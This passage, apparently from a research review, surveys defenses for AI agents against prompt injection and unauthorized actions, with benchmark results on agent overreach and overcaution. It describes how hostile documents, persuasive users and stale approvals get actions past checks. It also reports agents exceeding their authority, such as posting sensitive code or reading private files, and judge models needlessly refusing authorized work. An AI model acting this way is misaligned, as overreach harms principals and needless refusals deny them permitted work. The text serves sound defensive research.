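| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.6% | 70.4% |

When the researchers added a check on the contents of each call, the system accepted none of these proposals. Hiding tools influences what the agent plans, but most of the protection came from this later check.

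### What the agent can still read

A policy on actions does little about information the agent has already obtained. Conseca judges each call separately, so it could let the agent read a confidential file and then email a colleague. Sapien can relate one call to another, but Tiffany and colleagues found that it often left reading tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate exploration. These permissions accounted for 16.1% of the attacks Sapien failed to block on AgentDojo. One attacker's goal was only to make the agent open a chosen web page, which can be enough to send data out.

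FIDES follows the data after the agent has gained access to it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label every piece of data with who may read it, as well as whether it is trusted. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. Suppose Alice and the manager may read the records, and the manager and a lawyer may read some notes. A summary of both has the label

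{Alice, manager} ∩ {manager, lawyer} = {manager}.

The assistant can write the summary, but the software won't let it send the summary to Alice. The designers choose this rule before the task starts, but its effect depends on what the assistant reads.

Opening hidden untrusted text would restrict the planner's later actions, so the planner can instead send questions about the text to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let the planner rely on it.

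With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself to stop them all. Hiding it did let the agent do more work under the policies. With the checks on, FIDES finished 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery made FIDES 6.3% less successful than the basic planner.

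Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't stop every leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind its choices. *AgentTell*'s example of the guide for Premium subscribers was roughly this kind of leak, because the choice of page revealed the user's plan. Tiffany and colleagues point out that people also have to assign the labels to the data sources. They add that such systems automatically approve actions that no untrusted text has influenced, so the systems don't catch an agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker's help.

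### Plans that can't adapt

Costa and colleagues give a definition that shows how much a fixed plan can do. Let *D* be the possible states of the data, and let *T*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, including the final reply, that complete the task when the data are *d*. The task is data independent if

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turn out to be. "Post my three latest emails to Slack" is data independent because the agent can fetch the emails and pass them on without reading them. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is not, because no single sequence works for every list.

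A planner that never reads the data, and has no second model to read it, can complete only data-independent tasks. CaMeL can do more because its second model can read text and its program can branch. But the branches have to cover the possibilities in advance, which is hard when the data is a to-do list that could contain almost anything.

A policy on permissions gives the agent more freedom, but it can still block a legitimate approach that the policy's author didn't foresee. Some of Conseca's policies stopped the agent from creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent couldn't find another way. Sapien blocked correct actions for similar reasons, in one case because the request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

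A wrong refusal matters less when the agent has another way to complete the task. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare, but the agent followed only 31% of them with a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the one action the task required, such as changing a payment.

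An early policy can also help the agent plan. Sapien shows its policy to the agent as an outline of the expected steps. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent finished both with and without Sapien, it needed 19.9% fewer rounds of planning with the policy. But writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, so the average Toolathlon task took longer with Sapien, 679 seconds against 548 without it. AgentDojo's tasks were too short for the policy to reduce planning.

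### Permitted tools and unclear requests

Most of the attacks that got past Sapien used permitted tools in permitted ways, but put harmful content in a file, a message or the agent's final answer. These attacks, together with a smaller number in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted source, made up 82.1% of Sapien's failures on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. The report task has the same weakness. If the limits allow one email to Alice, a hostile document can't add Bob as a recipient, but it might get a false figure into the summary.

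These percentages are pessimistic by design, because Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool every language model that read untrusted text, including those that check whether a summary is faithful. In practice, those checks would presumably stop some attacks.

The model that sets the limits can also misread a harmless request. Zhu and Wang asked their three models to write certificates for 55 requests. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73–85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18–58%. These errors explain many of the 40 improper drafts. In 24 of them, the agent proposed to create something with a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate did not adequately limit the amount. A later analysis of the same runs found that stricter limits would have rejected all 40 but cut the share of harmless tasks that produced a usable draft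 from 33.3% to 13.9%.

Some requests are too vague to produce good limits. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any email. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could ask the user which Bob they mean before writing the policy. Sapien doesn't do this yet, and it would have to ask before the agent had opened the inbox and learned that there were two Bobs.

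### Loosening the limits under control

Two other systems let the limits change during the task. One is *DRIFT* (2025), in which a model first writes the sequence of tool calls it expects the task to need and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from that sequence, another model judges whether the departure is acceptable. A third component searches the agent's memory for instructions that conflict with the user's request and removes them. Allowing departures should let the agent adapt, but a language model decides whether the limits loosen.

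Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, raise this objection to DRIFT. Their own system lets a language model propose new limits, but software decides which proposals need approval. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, does the comparison. Progent treats any other change as an expansion and sends it for approval. Even if hostile text manipulates the model that writes the policy, it therefore gains no permissions as long as the approver rejects the change.

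In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a particular email. The first policy lets the agent only find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools, and this expansion requires approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically limits Slack messages to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a permission to send email, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

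On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, these were the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person approves the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent finished about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

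The first policy, set before the agent had read any outside data, accounted for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of the reduction on AgentDojo. This is some of the best evidence for setting limits early. The updates let the agent finish more tasks than the first policy alone and made it slightly safer. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to consider. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who would spot a malicious address and never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

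These figures aren't comparable with Sapien's. Shi and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a working agent, which resists some attacks on its own. Tiffany and colleagues counted everything that a fully hijacked agent could do, so Sapien's 5–7% on AgentDojo may well represent stronger protection than Progent's 1%. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because a policy on tool calls can't distinguish a bad choice from a good one.

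Sapien loosens its limits only where the user has told the agent to take instructions from somewhere else. If the user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy lets the agent open the list and leaves a gap after that step. Once the agent has fetched the list, Sapien fills the gap with a policy for the listed tasks. Zhu and Wang propose something similar for a request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks. The first certificate covers the search, and the server issues another for the deletion only after the user has chosen a record.

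### Evidence for a choice and authority to widen the grant

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its grant from information that would enlarge the grant. Suppose the grant lets an assistant send a report to the partner organization's designated contact, and a trusted directory identifies that person as Alice. An assistant that ignored everything it read after its limits were set couldn't find her address, and looking it up doesn't enlarge the grant. A document that asks for a copy to be sent to Bob would add a recipient, which a document has no authority to do, even if the rest of its contents are relevant.

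Progent's solver can detect the second case, because adding Bob enlarges the set of permitted calls, but it can't detect every misuse of the first. If the grant allows mail to anyone at the partner organization and Bob works there too, a policy that limits the recipient to Bob counts as a narrowing, and Progent would accept it automatically. So a system also needs to control which source may make which choice. The Sapien policy for the report does this by requiring the address to come from the directory. It doesn't fix Alice's address in advance, so if her address changes, the agent can use the new one as long as it looks her up after the change.

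Limiting the format of an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer is only yes or no, but it determines whether confidential data leave the organization. FIDES can limit an untrusted source to a one-bit answer, but someone still has to decide whether that source may answer this question.

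A user can also give a source authority in advance, as with the to-do list. Anyone who can edit the list then has some of the user's authority. As Tiffany and colleagues note, an attacker with that access doesn't need prompt injection and can just add a task. Zhou and Zhang suggest allowing such instructions only within a bounded set of actions. Progent can enforce this limit through permanent rules that take priority over the policy for any one task. If one of those rules forbids sending records outside the organization to anyone except Alice, a task added to the list can't make the agent send them to Bob.

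## Systems that check every action at the moment it is taken

Systems that fix an agent's limits early still check each tool call against those limits before carrying it out. This later check can use facts that weren't available when the task arrived. While the assistant is planning, "send the summary to the partner's contact" may be the most precise description of the step. When the assistant calls the mail tool, the software has the address, text and attachments, and can check whether the address is still Alice's.

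UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, give the example of a program that publishes a makeup quiz for one student. The approval names the student, the opening and closing times, and a digital fingerprint of the questions. The approval expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once. Just before publishing, the software checks that nothing has changed and that nobody has already attempted the quiz. If someone edits a question after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software does not publish the quiz.

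*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and identifies four recurring root causes of security problems, including authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". The obvious remedy is to check every action, which complete mediation also requires.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for making this check in the same way across different agent products. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the design and tests it. (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the main implementation.)

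A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. Separate rules cover each kind of action, such as refunds. The agent's framework runs a hook, a piece of code that holds up every tool call until it has a decision. The decision comes from a function

authorize(*T*, *P*, Π) → (*D*, *L*),

where *T* is the tool call with its arguments and context, *P* is the passport and Π is the set of rules. *D* is the decision, which can be to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person, and *L* is a signed log entry.

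The software first confirms that the passport is active and covers this kind of action. It then finds the relevant rules, checks that the passport has a high enough level of identity verification, and tests the arguments against each rule. The main implementation doesn't yet include escalation. The design has five required properties:

- Determinism: the same inputs always give the same decision.
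- Completeness: every valid input gets a decision.
- Fail-closed: an invalid passport or a missing rule leads to a denial.
- Non-bypassability: no call runs without an "allow".
- Auditability: every decision leaves a signed record.

The fourth property depends on the framework running the hook before every call, which Uchibeke has to assume.

For the main test, the company invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize. The contest produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. The paper gives success rates for the easiest and hardest of its five levels:

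| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | No permitted actions, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Nobody could have won, because a policy with no permitted actions and a $0 limit refuses every transfer, including legitimate ones. The zero shows that players couldn't talk their way past the hook, but not how well a usable policy would work. Players also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

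The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. That is short compared with most tool calls.

### What a persuasive message can still change

In several sessions, players convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and it made the tool call. The software blocked the transfer because the amount was over the limit or the recipient wasn't on the list.

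The players' arguments made no difference at that point because the rules don't take the conversation as input. If a second model had made the check after reading the same conversation, the players' story would have been part of its evidence.

An attacker can still influence any value that the agent's model fills in. In Uchibeke's example of a refund policy, each request must include a reason code from a permitted list. A customer who falsely convinces the model that a parcel never arrived can get it to enter a permitted code, and the request will pass the check. Fixed rules therefore protect against persuasion only when the software gets the facts they check from a source other than the model.

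The same weakness can appear without an attacker. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a rule that blocks a change if the record has a newer version than the one the agent read. When the software took the version number from the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when the software itself kept track of which version the agent had read. Most of the errors came from models that were bad at copying the number. Phi-4-mini, for example, miscopied it in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

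Rules can also be badly written. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### The gap between the check and the action

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of the check-to-use gap in language-model agents. They found possible gaps in 56 of 66 tasks and tested three countermeasures, each changing a different part of the agent's loop.

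In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the request before the agent plans, to discourage plans that check something and rely on the result later. This only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, probably because the original requests left little choice about which tools to use.

State integrity monitoring adds a check on the sequence of calls. GPT-4o first labeled the pairs of tools in which the second might rely on something the first had read. When the agent used such a pair, the software stopped the call and alerted the user. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced. GPT-4o based the labels only on the tools' descriptions, not on the user's request.

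Tool fusing combines such a pair of calls into a single operation. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. It also means the model can't react to the first result, so fusing is fine for looking up Alice's address and mailing the report to it, but not for reading her reply and deciding whether to send the report.

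Together, the three methods reduced the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or about three fewer tasks out of 66. They also shortened the gap between check and action, which is the more substantial result.

A web page can also change within a single step, while the model is deciding where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed when prices or other data changed. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity rather than its position, but this doesn't help when the price changes and the button stays the same.

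The researchers then added code to one agent that records changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the click, the code checks for relevant changes and, if it finds any, cancels the action and alerts the user. Attacks succeeded in all 14 cases without this check and in none with it. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close this gap completely by letting an agent submit a click with a condition, and carrying out the click only if the condition still holds.

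### One purchase, two agents

A system can check every action correctly and still allow more than the principal authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a principal authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but the principal ends up with two items.

The first version of the Open Agent Passport also checks each call separately, so several small transfers can add up to more than the principal intended. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

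The remedy is a shared record that all the agents have to use. If the limit is *m* items, and the agents have already bought *u* and reserved *r*, the software accepts a new reservation only if

*u* + *r* + 1 ≤ *m*.

The software has to check that the item is available and record the reservation in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. Otherwise two agents could both find the item available and reserve it.

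Suppose the first agent reserves the item, places the order and gets no answer. The order may have gone through, so a second attempt could buy a second item. If both attempts carry the same request identifier, a shop that supports duplicate detection can avoid filling the order twice. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the order or use a different tool, and the new request would not have the old identifier.

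The reservation still helps in that case. Until someone knows whether the first order went through, the software can treat the item as possibly bought and stop any agent from ordering it elsewhere. This blocks useful work if the first order failed, so someone has to check with the shop.

If the principal withdraws the grant after the timeout, the software can refuse a retry, but it can't cancel the original order without the shop's cooperation.

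### Revocation while the job is running

Santos-Grueiro tested revocation near the end of longer jobs. Coding agents fixed old bugs in a software library, ran the tests and prepared to publish the result. After an agent had read the approval to publish to the production system, the owner withdrew the approval without telling the agent. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had four runs each. A service that checked only the code's version published all twelve changes. When the service also checked, at the moment of publishing, whether the approval was still valid, it published none. In eleven of those twelve runs, the agent then published to a staging system, for which it had separate permission and which its instructions named as a fallback.

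In a related test, the agents could look up their current authority, but this helped only when they did. GPT looked it up in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet looked it up in 12, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22.

Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose a manager approves draft 7 of the report, then approves draft 8, then withdraws the second approval. The checker looks for a live approval and finds the one for draft 7. It then looks for an approval that names the current draft and finds the withdrawn one for draft 8. Draft 8 passes both tests even though no one currently approves it. Santos-Grueiro, who describes a similar case with a support ticket, therefore requires every part of the justification to belong to the same approval.

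Revocation is harder when one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action, because the service that acts can't stop the approval records from changing. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. If the approval is revoked, the permit can still be used until it expires. A shorter lifetime shortens that period but causes more permits to expire unused.

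### Checking the procedure as well as the action

Some rules apply to what an agent does before it takes a consequential action. A telecom company may require its support agent to diagnose a fault before suggesting a repair. An agent that skips the diagnosis and tells the customer to reset the phone breaks the rule without making a tool call that changes a record.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, show why a later check can't repair this. Let *P* be the set of partial conversations that can still continue to an end that complies with the policy. A first deviation is a conversation τ and a next step *e* such that

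τ ∈ *P* but τ*e* ∉ *P*.

By definition, no continuation of τ*e* complies with the procedure, so even a perfect checker can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every possible first deviation. A checker that runs only when the agent tries to change a record will miss the premature advice.

The PolicyGuide system starts with a flowchart that a language model wrote from the company's policy. Before the agent answers each user message, a second model works out how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the next required step. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the call and the second model gives new guidance.

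The researchers used GPT 5.4 for both roles in simulated customer-service tasks. PolicyGuard is an earlier system that checks only proposed changes to records.

| Measure | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail tasks completed in all four attempts | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom tasks completed in all four attempts | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
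| Telecom runs with the right result and procedure | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |
| Successful attacks by manipulative airline customers | 20.0% | 12.5% | 8.7% |

The gain is largest in telecom, where about half the policy's requirements concern the order of steps. In the other two domains, fewer than 5% do, and the retail gain isn't statistically significant. Giving the agent the flowchart without the second model didn't help it complete more of the tasks that required a change, so the outside tracking seems to matter.

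PolicyGuide guides the agent more than it enforces rules. It removes only the first unauthorized change after each user message, so an agent that ignores the guidance and immediately tries again will succeed. The checker is also a language model that reads the conversation, so a user might persuade it, although it is supposed to accept only tool results as proof of eligibility. PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 per conversation.

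### Authority that changes with conditions

A grant of authority can stop being appropriate even if nobody changes it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested it under certain assumptions about market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results no longer justify letting the agent trade on its own. The proposed system would then lower the agent's limits, require human approval or allow only recommendations. The agent can regain authority when the evidence supports it again, but never beyond the maximum the principal originally set.

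Each change in the agent's authority advances a number called the epoch. Suppose the system authorizes an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the epoch advances to 42. The software at the end of the queue rejects the order, which then needs a new authorization.

Shajari tested this only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that real evidence about an agent would change that agent's authority at the right times.

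### Safe actions that a check blocks

Rejecting every order from an old epoch can block safe orders, because a small order might fit within the new limit too. Zheng and colleagues measured how much safe work different tests block when something changes just before an action. In one of their cases, an agent is about to release a set of data that has passed validation. The release becomes unsafe if a later validation fails but stays safe if someone only updates an audit entry, yet both changes give the record a new version number.

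| What the check looks for | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Share of all decisions that ended in safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 29.0% |
| A new version of this record | 80% | 38.1% |
| A safety condition that no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let an unsafe change through under the conditions the researchers had declared. (The last column includes cases where the right response was to refuse.) All three checked and made the change in one database operation. When the software checked first and made the change separately, and the researchers altered the record in between, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe change, the same as with no check.

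Testing the actual conditions is clearly best if the list of conditions is complete. The researchers also tried five hazards that weren't on the list, and all five got through the check.

Browser agents face a similar tradeoff. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger needless pauses. They measured blocked attacks and delays, but not how often these pauses would interrupt ordinary work.

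When an agent loses authority partway through a job, it may still be able to finish in a permitted way, for example by renewing a lapsed condition. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of the protected service, such an option remained open in 42 runs per model. Each of the five models took it in 9 to 30 of those runs.

A late refusal can also waste the agent's earlier work. The coding agents had already fixed and tested the software when the service refused to publish it. An early check wouldn't have saved that work, because the approval was still valid when they started, though it would have helped if the agents had never had permission to publish. These experiments measured refusals and outcomes but not the planning lost before each refusal, so they don't show how much work an early check would save.

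### What a late check cannot undo

Even if the software blocks the email to Alice, the assistant has already read the records, and withdrawing its access doesn't remove them from its context. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly excludes information that an agent has already disclosed.

The passport can also refuse reads before they happen, because it has rules for opening files and fetching web pages. But its hook runs only on tool calls, so it misses information that an agent reveals by asking a question in an ordinary reply. Suppose a support agent asks a caller, "Is this about the account we froze on Monday?" before confirming who the caller is. The passport can later refuse to unfreeze the account, but the caller has already learned that it is frozen. PolicyGuide might prevent this, because it runs before the agent replies and its flowchart puts identification first.

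Someone could also gradually work out the policy from the passport's denials by trying different recipients and amounts. Denials come with a reason, such as a recipient who isn't on the permitted list, and the agent can pass this reason on to the user.

An assistant can disclose information while planning, through steps that look like harmless preparation. To compare ways of producing the report, it might ask an outside analysis company for a quote and describe the records. If the software later blocks the upload, the company still knows what kind of records the principal holds. An action check could have prevented that disclosure only if its rules treated the request for a quote as a disclosure.

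## Measurements of whether language models act on their own view of their authority

Where no software rule covers an action, as with the request for a quote, the model's own judgment is the only check. A model can misjudge what it is allowed to do, or judge correctly and act against its judgment. Clearer limits should help a model that misjudges its authority but may do little for one whose judgment doesn't affect its actions.

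### Overreach when nothing blocks it

The overreach rate of 19.2% in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* comes from AuthorizationBench, which has 286 simulated tasks built from 44 documented incidents. Each task has an instruction, criteria for finishing it and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the principal asked an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent found the fix but also posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the principal's account.

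The agent is technically able to take every action on the list, but the task requires none of them. It sees no warning against them, so it has to infer its authority from the instruction and the circumstances. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes at least one listed action.

Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Overreach ranged from 10.5% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. Agents overreached about as often when they finished the task (19.1% of runs) as when they didn't (19.7%).

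These figures don't estimate how often agents overreach in everyday use, because every task contains something that could lead an agent to overreach, and the original incidents are ones that somebody noticed and wrote about. The figures could also be too low for these tasks, since an agent might overreach in a way that isn't on the list. A language model scored the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overreach in 97.

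If agents overreached because they hadn't thought enough, more reasoning should help. Overall it made almost no difference:

| Model | Overreach at low effort | Overreach at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

The fall for GPT-5.6 Sol and the rise for Claude Sonnet 5 are both statistically significant, and they roughly cancel out. Models can also explore more at higher effort. In one task, the user asked for a target figure that was in the agent's workspace. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash listed running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and kept going until it ran out of steps.

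The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure. In one version, the agent faced a prompt injection, such as a direct command or a forged approval. In the other, it faced ordinary pressure, such as a shortcut that saved several steps or an expired instruction that still looked current. Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under injection (17.6%), and this was true of all four models.

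This limits what an early check can achieve, because some of the ordinary pressures, such as vague or conflicting instructions from the principal, are already there when the task arrives. It doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous than ordinary pressures, because the injections were prepared in advance and didn't adapt to the agent.

A check for harm would also miss much of the overreach. In 91 pairs that differed in whether the unauthorized action did direct harm, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% of runs without it. The difference isn't statistically significant.

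### Asking the principal

Agents in AuthorizationBench could ask the principal a question at any time. A language model played the principal and answered only when contacted. It approved proposals within the agent's authority and refused the listed actions. In 31.8% of runs, agents asked at least one question before finishing. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreach were 40% lower in runs with a question.

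This comparison does not show that checking before acting helps, because it only separates runs with a question before *completion* from runs without one. An agent that overreached on its third step and asked a question on its tenth would still count as having asked. In 214 of the 313 runs with both overreach and a question, the agent asked its first question only after it had first overreached.

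Counting only the questions that came before any overreach makes the association look much stronger. By that count, agents overreached in 99 of 2,034 runs with a question (4.9%) and 1,216 of 4,830 without one (25.2%). But this comparison is biased in the other direction, because an agent that never overreached had the whole run to ask, while one that overreached on its third step had only two steps.

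The agents also chose when to ask, and the tasks that prompted questions may differ from those that didn't. An obviously doubtful action might lead an agent both to ask and to hold back, even if asking didn't make it hold back. Claude Sonnet 5 asked before finishing in 40% of runs at low effort and 51% at high effort, yet it overreached more at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol also asked more often at high effort, but it overreached less.

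To find out whether asking prevents overreach, researchers would have to make agents ask at a fixed point in randomly chosen runs. Even then, the results might not apply to real principals, because the simulated principal was unusually helpful. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* notes that real principals may be unavailable, change their minds or respond to how the agent frames its request, and it calls for studies with people before anyone treats the association between asking and overreach as causal.

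### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures both what models do and whether they think they are allowed to do it, using the same scenarios. AuthorizationBench records only what agents do. DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. In one, a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the proposed action either moves a generated thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

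In the judging test, ten models saw the proposed action and chose a response. In the acting test, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. They didn't see the proposed action and had to work out what to do themselves. They could always ask the user a question instead of calling a tool. These are the shares of attempts that ended with the model asking permission or putting a question to the user:

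| Model | When judging | When acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

All ten models asked less often as agents than as judges. The two that asked most often as judges were among the five that asked least often as agents, so choosing the model that seemed most careful as a judge could mean choosing one of the least careful agents. Still, each model tended to call the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it had more often judged that it could act.

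A model that builds its own action can be right to ask less often, because it can choose a safer action than the proposal, such as using the Trash instead of permanent deletion, and may then not need permission. This seems to have been rare. Two reviewers examined a sample of the calls to the proposed tool and estimated that about 94% and 96% of such calls did essentially what the proposal would have done.

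It's less clear how often the models should have asked. The reference answers came from three computer-science students who often disagreed, especially about the reason for not acting. The students were also more permissive about actions the user hadn't requested, whereas the models, as judges, treated the limits of the request as nearly absolute. Pochampally changed the instruction so that it no longer requested the proposed action, as when a user asks for a review of calendar conflicts and an agent proposes to move a meeting. The models' rate of choosing to act then fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

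Models were also overcautious as judges in other benchmarks that Pochampally cites. In SteerBench-Work, models were shown an action to judge, and they wrongly held up authorized work much more often than they let unsafe work through. In AgentBoundary, models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. So a designer who adds a separate model to judge every action should expect less overreach but also some needless refusals.

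### Why the gap is hard to explain

Pochampally documents the gap between judging and acting but doesn't claim to explain it, because the two tests differ in several ways:

- The judge sees a finished proposal, while the agent has to build its own action.
- The judge picks from a menu, while the agent returns a tool call, a question, a refusal or an explanation.
- The judge's instructions ask whether the action is sufficiently authorized, while the agent's never mention permission.

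The format of a question alone can change a model's answers a great deal. When Pochampally put the same judging question in five equivalent formats, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of choosing to act varied by as much as 52.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2.

The mention of permission seems a likely cause, but the data can't confirm it.

Pochampally ran one experiment that separated some of the differences. It used 48 new cases with written rules and varied whether the model saw the proposed action and whether it asked through a type of reply or a tool. Neither change clearly affected how often the models asked. But the models were making almost every decision correctly, which left little room for a difference. Pochampally recommends repeating the experiment on ambiguous scenarios, where the gap arose.

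### When someone has written the rule down

The gap matters less when the rules are explicit. Pochampally gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 96 cases in which the right decision followed from a written policy. Under one policy, an agent may move an employee-only meeting if its time slot isn't protected. The models had to call the right tool or ask for approval.

The three models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and their accuracy on cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had asked in only 4.2% of its attempts at the ambiguous tasks, had the lowest score, 97.3%. The three models were also correct at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail benchmark, where the policy required the customer to confirm a change.

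In a related study with five model families, models acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 attempts. In the 268 attempts where they asked and the user said no, no model took the forbidden action.

These cases were short and supplied all the relevant facts, so they were easier than a long job. In PolicyGuide's telecom tests, a written flowchart wasn't enough to keep an agent to a procedure over a whole conversation. Still, the results from the short cases suggest that current models can follow stated limits, and that much of the difficulty is in turning a vague request into a stated limit. An early check could supply that limit if it produced a specific rule and not just a yes or no.

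Asking the user can produce such a rule, but only if the answer resolves the question. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from the acting test. The agent went ahead after 117 of the 120 simple permission questions. The other 107 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or mixed permission with a request for information. A plain yes often left these unresolved, and the agent acted after only a third of the questions about timing, for example.

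### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

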